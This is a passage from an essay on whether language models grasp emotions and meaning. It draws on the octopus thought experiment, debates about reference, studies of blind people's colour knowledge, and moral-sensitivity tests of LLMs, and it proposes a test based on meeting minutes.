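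The third argument is that writers often leave out the obvious. People seldom mention the colour of a banana unless it is green. *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories* (Hauptman, Keil and colleagues, 2025) cites work showing that this can mislead modestly sized language models, which sometimes give "green" as the colour of a banana. Similar omissions may mislead models about feelings, since a novelist whose heroine finds her lost child rarely adds that the heroine was relieved.

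Larger models seem to overcome this. A version of GPT-4 trained only on text gives brown as the color of aardvarks and pink as the color of axolotls. Stories also provide indirect evidence of unstated feelings, which usually affect what the character does next, as when Marta said she was busy. Such omissions probably slow learning without preventing it.

Writers also leave out nearly everything that doesn't matter, which is harder to recover. Chekhov advised playwrights not to put a loaded rifle on the stage unless somebody was going to fire it, and most storytellers follow some version of the rule. When a story mentions that a name is missing from a list, the reader can already infer that it matters. Real minutes also contain the broken projector, the parking arrangements and the date of the next meeting. Models train on minutes, logs and transcripts too, but those rarely record what anyone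 present noticed. So a model rarely gets the irrelevant details together with a record of what someone noticed among them. A child gets both at once, with an adult nearby to point out which details matter. If this is right, models should do well on tidy vignettes and worse when the relevant detail is buried, which researchers can test.

### The octopus and the man who had heard of Peano

*Climbing towards NLU* (2020), by the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, illustrates the doubt about models with a thought experiment. Two English speakers, A and B, live alone on separate islands and write to each other by telegraph. A very clever octopus taps the undersea cable. It has never seen either island, but it learns to predict B's replies from which messages tend to follow which. Then it cuts the cable and starts answering A itself. It manages small talk, and when A describes a catapult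 she has built for coconuts, it can reply with praise that she believes is B's. But when a bear attacks her and she asks how to defend herself with some sticks, the octopus can't help, because it doesn't know what a bear or a stick is.

Bender and Koller conclude that a system trained only on the form of language, meaning the words and their order, cannot learn what the words mean, because meaning relates words to something outside language. In their example, an octopus that has learned language only by intercepting telegrams cannot advise a person who is being chased by a bear. The example is a poor predictor of what current models can say. They will give sensible advice, since their training text, unlike the telegrams, includes accounts by people who have met bears. But the argument is about whether the system understands its advice, and good advice doesn't prove that it does.

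The octopus could learn jealousy too. Suppose a third castaway rows over, and B's messages get shorter whenever A mentions having lunch with him. The octopus would learn this pattern, and if it replied to A in B's place, it would keep its messages short after A mentioned a lunch, and A would conclude that B was jealous. The octopus would have learned the situation type and the response as text, without wanting to be at any of the lunches.

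In *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, Mandelkern and Linzen (2023) answer a closely related argument, that a model's words can't refer to anything because the model has only ever had strings of symbols. In their example, Luke has read one sentence about the mathematician Peano, and it credited Peano with a proof that was really Gödel's. Luke texts a friend that Peano proved arithmetic incomplete. If ants happened to trace the same sentence in the sand, they would have said nothing. But Luke has said something false about Peano, even though the only thing he believes about Peano fits Gödel.

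On this view, Luke differs from the ants because he belongs to a community whose use of the name goes back through a chain of speakers to Peano. The idea comes from the philosophers Hilary Putnam and Saul Kripke. The strings a model trains on have the same history, whether or not the model has access to it, because they are words that people used to refer to things. So if models count as members of our linguistic community, their words refer as Luke's do. Mandelkern and Linzen claim that the question to ask is whether models are members, and that a lack of experience doesn't answer it. They don't claim to have proved that models are members.

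Others think the membership condition is harder to meet. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) objects that, on Kripke's own account, a speaker borrows a name's reference only by *intending* to use it as others do, and denies that models have such intentions. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) adds that inheriting a causal link to human speech may not be enough unless learning or selection has also given the model functions that involve the world. Mandelkern and Linzen accept that some intention may be necessary, but think it could be as minimal as the one we would grant a child who uses names correctly and has never thought about how names work. They leave open whether models have such an intention.

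For emotions, it matters little whether a model's words refer. Putnam could talk about elms without being able to tell an elm from a beech, because he could leave it to experts to say which trees were elms. He could make true and false statements about elms, but he couldn't be relied on to find one in a wood. If Mandelkern and Linzen are right that models' words can refer, a model that writes "Nora is jealous" has made a statement about jealousy, and the description may be accurate. That doesn't settle whether the model would ever have attended to the face-down phone.

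Reference helps a little with the formal object. De Sousa thinks emotions have a semantics, as words do, and people's emotions sometimes borrow their objects from the community as Luke borrows "Peano". A new recruit may be ashamed of breaching a rule of mess etiquette that he doesn't understand, only because the others treat the breach as shameful. His shame is about whatever makes such things shameful, and he relies on the others to know what that is. But he already had a capacity for shame that could be directed at the etiquette, whereas in a model we would first have to find a response that borrows its object.

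### Whose scenarios?

Luke belongs more or less to one speech community. In a footnote, Mandelkern and Linzen agree with a reviewer that a language model might belong to many at once, which could leave the reference of its words partly indeterminate. Similarly, *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities* reports that GPT-4 sorted the same colours differently when asked in Russian than when asked in English. If even the boundary of a colour depends on the language of the question, what counts as an insult very likely depends on which character the model is writing as, such as a duellist or a dentist, so the model has no single formal object for wounded honour unless we specify whose honour we mean.

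This suggests a middle position, that a model holds the scenarios of the characters it can portray. De Sousa uses "repertoire" for the set of emotions a person can have, but a model clearly has something like an actor's repertoire, the set of parts she can play. It can write Othello, a toddler, and a woman who is pleased that her partner has fallen in love with someone else, and each of these characters would pay attention to different things in the same room.

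The distinction between noticing something and representing what a character notices is much harder to draw for a language model than for a human author. Shakespeare could write Othello's part without suspecting his own wife, and he had his own concerns to return to when he stopped writing. While a model writes as Othello, the details that matter to Othello determine its next word, and it may have no other concerns to contrast with his.

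The assistant character is the best candidate for such a background, since developers train it to be the same from one conversation to the next. To belong to the assistant, a scenario should operate when nobody has asked for a performance and should concern situations the assistant itself is in. Some of Anthropic's results on Claude fit this description, including the effect of the "desperate" representation on the code it writes and the concern it learned to show a lonely user.

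Other results suggest that the assistant has no scenarios of its own. The network uses the same emotion representations for whoever is speaking, and the researchers found no convincing sign of a lasting emotional state specific to one character. The assistant also lacks the history that made Nora want her own mother and not an affectionate aunt. Any user can fill the user's role. Some products keep notes about earlier conversations, but the model processes them like any other text. In this respect the assistant's attachments, if it has any, resemble the field mouse's fear, which anything fox-like will set off.

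So the assistant probably has a few patterns that link a situation to a response and affect its behavior, most of them related to helping people and completing tasks. Jealousy doesn't seem to be one of them, though the model could write a jealous assistant if asked.

### What blind people know about colour

People blind from birth are a natural comparison, because what they know about colour must come almost entirely from language. Some empiricist philosophers expected them to know little about it. Marina Bedny, a neuroscientist at Johns Hopkins University, has spent years studying what they know.

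In *Shared understanding of color among sighted and blind adults* (2021), Kim, Aheimer and colleagues found that blind and sighted adults sometimes disagree about what colour a thing is, but largely agree about how colour works. According to Indiana Public Media's *How Blind and Sighted People Understand Color* (2022), a blind participant who said that polar bears are black could sensibly explain that black would absorb heat and keep them warm. Participants also imagined an explorer finding unfamiliar objects on a remote island, and when they judged whether a second object of the same kind would have the same colour, blind people again answered much as sighted people did. Barratt, in a summary for the British Psychological Society, calls language "almost certain" to be the source of this knowledge.

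The later study by Hauptman and colleagues is more useful here because a text-only version of GPT-4 did the same task as the human participants. Nineteen adults blind from birth and fifty-nine sighted adults estimated how many colours each of sixty objects was likely to have. The objects came in pairs of similar shape. In each pair, bright colours would help one object do its job, as with a fairy-tale book, but would be useless or distracting on the other, as with an instruction manual.

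Individual sighted people's rankings agreed with those of a separate sighted group at 0.72 on average, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 means no relation. Blind people's rankings agreed with that group's at 0.59, and GPT-4's agreed with those of both blind and sighted people at about 0.5. Blind people, sighted people and GPT-4 all estimated more colours for objects that benefit from having them, by about the same margin. GPT-4 made some odd estimates, especially for scrapbooking tape.

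A sighted participant said that manuals are usually not too colourful "from my experience". A blind participant reasoned that a manual should have one colour, so that people could find it easily among other booklets. GPT-4 began its explanation "Most I've seen usually have a base color", although it had never processed an image. The blind participant worked the answer out from her own position, while GPT-4 gave an answer that would be normal from a sighted person but was false of itself. A model's explanation of why something made it sad could be false in the same way, so we should be careful with it.

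The comparison with blind people supports the optimists because it shows how much a learner can get from language without the relevant experience. Blind people can reason about the colours of objects that nobody has described to them, so their knowledge of colour goes well beyond a list of facts. Language also conveys associations that nobody sets out to teach. *Is Red Heavier Than Yellow Even for Blind?* (Barilari, de Heering and colleagues, 2018) found that people blind from early in life also judge red to be heavier than yellow, though less strongly than sighted people do.

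But a blind person lacks only one sense. She has been bored, has had her attention caught by a loud toy, and has searched for one booklet in a pile. When somebody tells her that bright colours catch a child's eye, she already knows what it is like to have her attention caught. Hauptman and colleagues conclude that people use theories about makers' intentions to infer what objects look like, and these theories presumably draw on such experiences. A model has no such experiences to connect with the words, so the case of blindness doesn't show what can be learned from language alone.

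A blind woman's knowledge of red is an imperfect analogy for a model's knowledge of jealousy, because colour is a property of things, whereas jealousy is a response to them. De Sousa's theory doesn't equate an emotion with a feeling, so under his theory the question is whether knowledge gained from language directs attention as sight does. On a simpler reading, the analogy favours those who say that models have only descriptions, because knowing about red isn't a way of seeing it.

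One result suggests that a model may not acquire the scenario from a description. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* describes a study by Connolly and colleagues in which most blind participants were highly accurate at naming the colours of fruits and vegetables, but didn't use colour when asked to sort them into groups. They could tell you that strawberries and tomatoes are both red, but didn't group them together for that reason. This is no failing, since they had little practical reason to sort by colour. Still, it clearly shows that people can know something when asked about it without it standing out to them otherwise.

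### Noticing without being asked

Human fear shows the same division. People who had only been told that a face signalled a shock reacted to it only when they recognised it. A test for models should therefore compare what they pick out unprompted with what they can say when asked.

Familiar scenes are best for this test, since a model can't be expected to notice anything in a situation it has never come across. For example, the minutes of a meeting might run to four pages. Page one records that Priya rebuilt the client database. On page four, after items on the projector, the budget and the parking, the manager thanks seven colleagues by name but not Priya. Researchers would give the model these minutes with one of three requests, then do the same with a second version in which the manager also thanks Priya.

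| What Priya asks for | A model with only a description | A model with the scenario |
|---|---|---|
| "Turn these into a list of action items and draft a short reply to my manager." | Writes much the same reply for both versions | Mentions the omission, or writes a different reply because of it |
| "Is there anything here I should think about before I reply?" | Brings up the budget | Brings up the missing name |
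| "Did my manager leave anyone out of the thanks?" | Says that Priya is missing | Says that Priya is missing |

The last request tests whether the model understands the situation, and both kinds of model should pass. The other two requests distinguish the two kinds of model. The first is the stricter test because it contains no hint that the minutes need a second look.

A model might detect the slight without mentioning it, so researchers should compare the two draft replies as well as count explicit mentions. Another model might bring up feelings whatever it reads, for example by telling Priya that she might feel overlooked in 60 of 100 trials with her name missing and in 55 of 100 with her name present. A missing name is also a hard case because the attention mechanism weights only words that are present, so some scenes should turn on something that is there, such as a phone lying face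 down. Finally, researchers should give the minutes to people too, because Priya would spot her own missing name at once but many of her colleagues might not.

The closest studies so far test whether models can identify moral features when asked for them outright. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, first gave six models twelve short moral cases from the published literature, and had 590 people compare the models' answers with one another and with answers from members of the public. The cases were tidy, and no model did worse than the public on any of the five questions. GPT-4o was best at picking out the morally important features, with a score implying that a rater would prefer its answer to the human one about 58% of the time. The models' results are more impressive because the human answer for each case was the best of several.

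Kilov and colleagues then wrote new cases that placed the relevant features among irrelevant details. Several of the models did significantly worse than people at identifying what mattered. We would expect this from learners trained on stories that already left out irrelevant details. The result is weaker evidence against current systems, because the models tested, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, are well behind the best ones available now.

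In a newer study from the same group, *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, Kilov, Guyot and colleagues (2026) report more encouraging results. They wrote 1,000 moral cases with the help of other models, then added three kinds of noise: an unrelated emotional story before the case, irrelevant details within it, or an unrelated chat history. Eight models listed the morally relevant features of each case with and without the noise. The noise often changed how many features a model listed, but a program that compares texts by meaning found that the lists stayed similar. The paper suggests that some of the earlier pessimism came from poor methods.

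Newer models may well be better at this, but the method measures only whether a model agrees with itself, so a model that overlooks the same feature both times gets a perfect score. The researchers rely on earlier comparisons with people to show that models do well on the clean cases. They also chose the cases that scored highest on a dictionary of morally loaded words. Such words give the model a good deal of help in a case about cruelty or betrayal, whereas nothing in the vocabulary of Priya's minutes suggests that anything is wrong.

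Both studies also tell the model what to look for. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (2026) isolates the effect of such a cue, though only on single sentences. It has 14 openly available models complete phrases such as "Stealing medicine for a dying child is morally", with and without the final word. The paper locates parts of each network whose output, when copied from one version of a sentence into another, changes the moral answer. Researchers could use the same comparison on Priya's minutes, recording the network's emotion representations just after the list of thanks and again after somebody asks whether the manager left anyone out. If nothing resembling hurt or indignation became active until the question, the model would be working out the slight only when asked.
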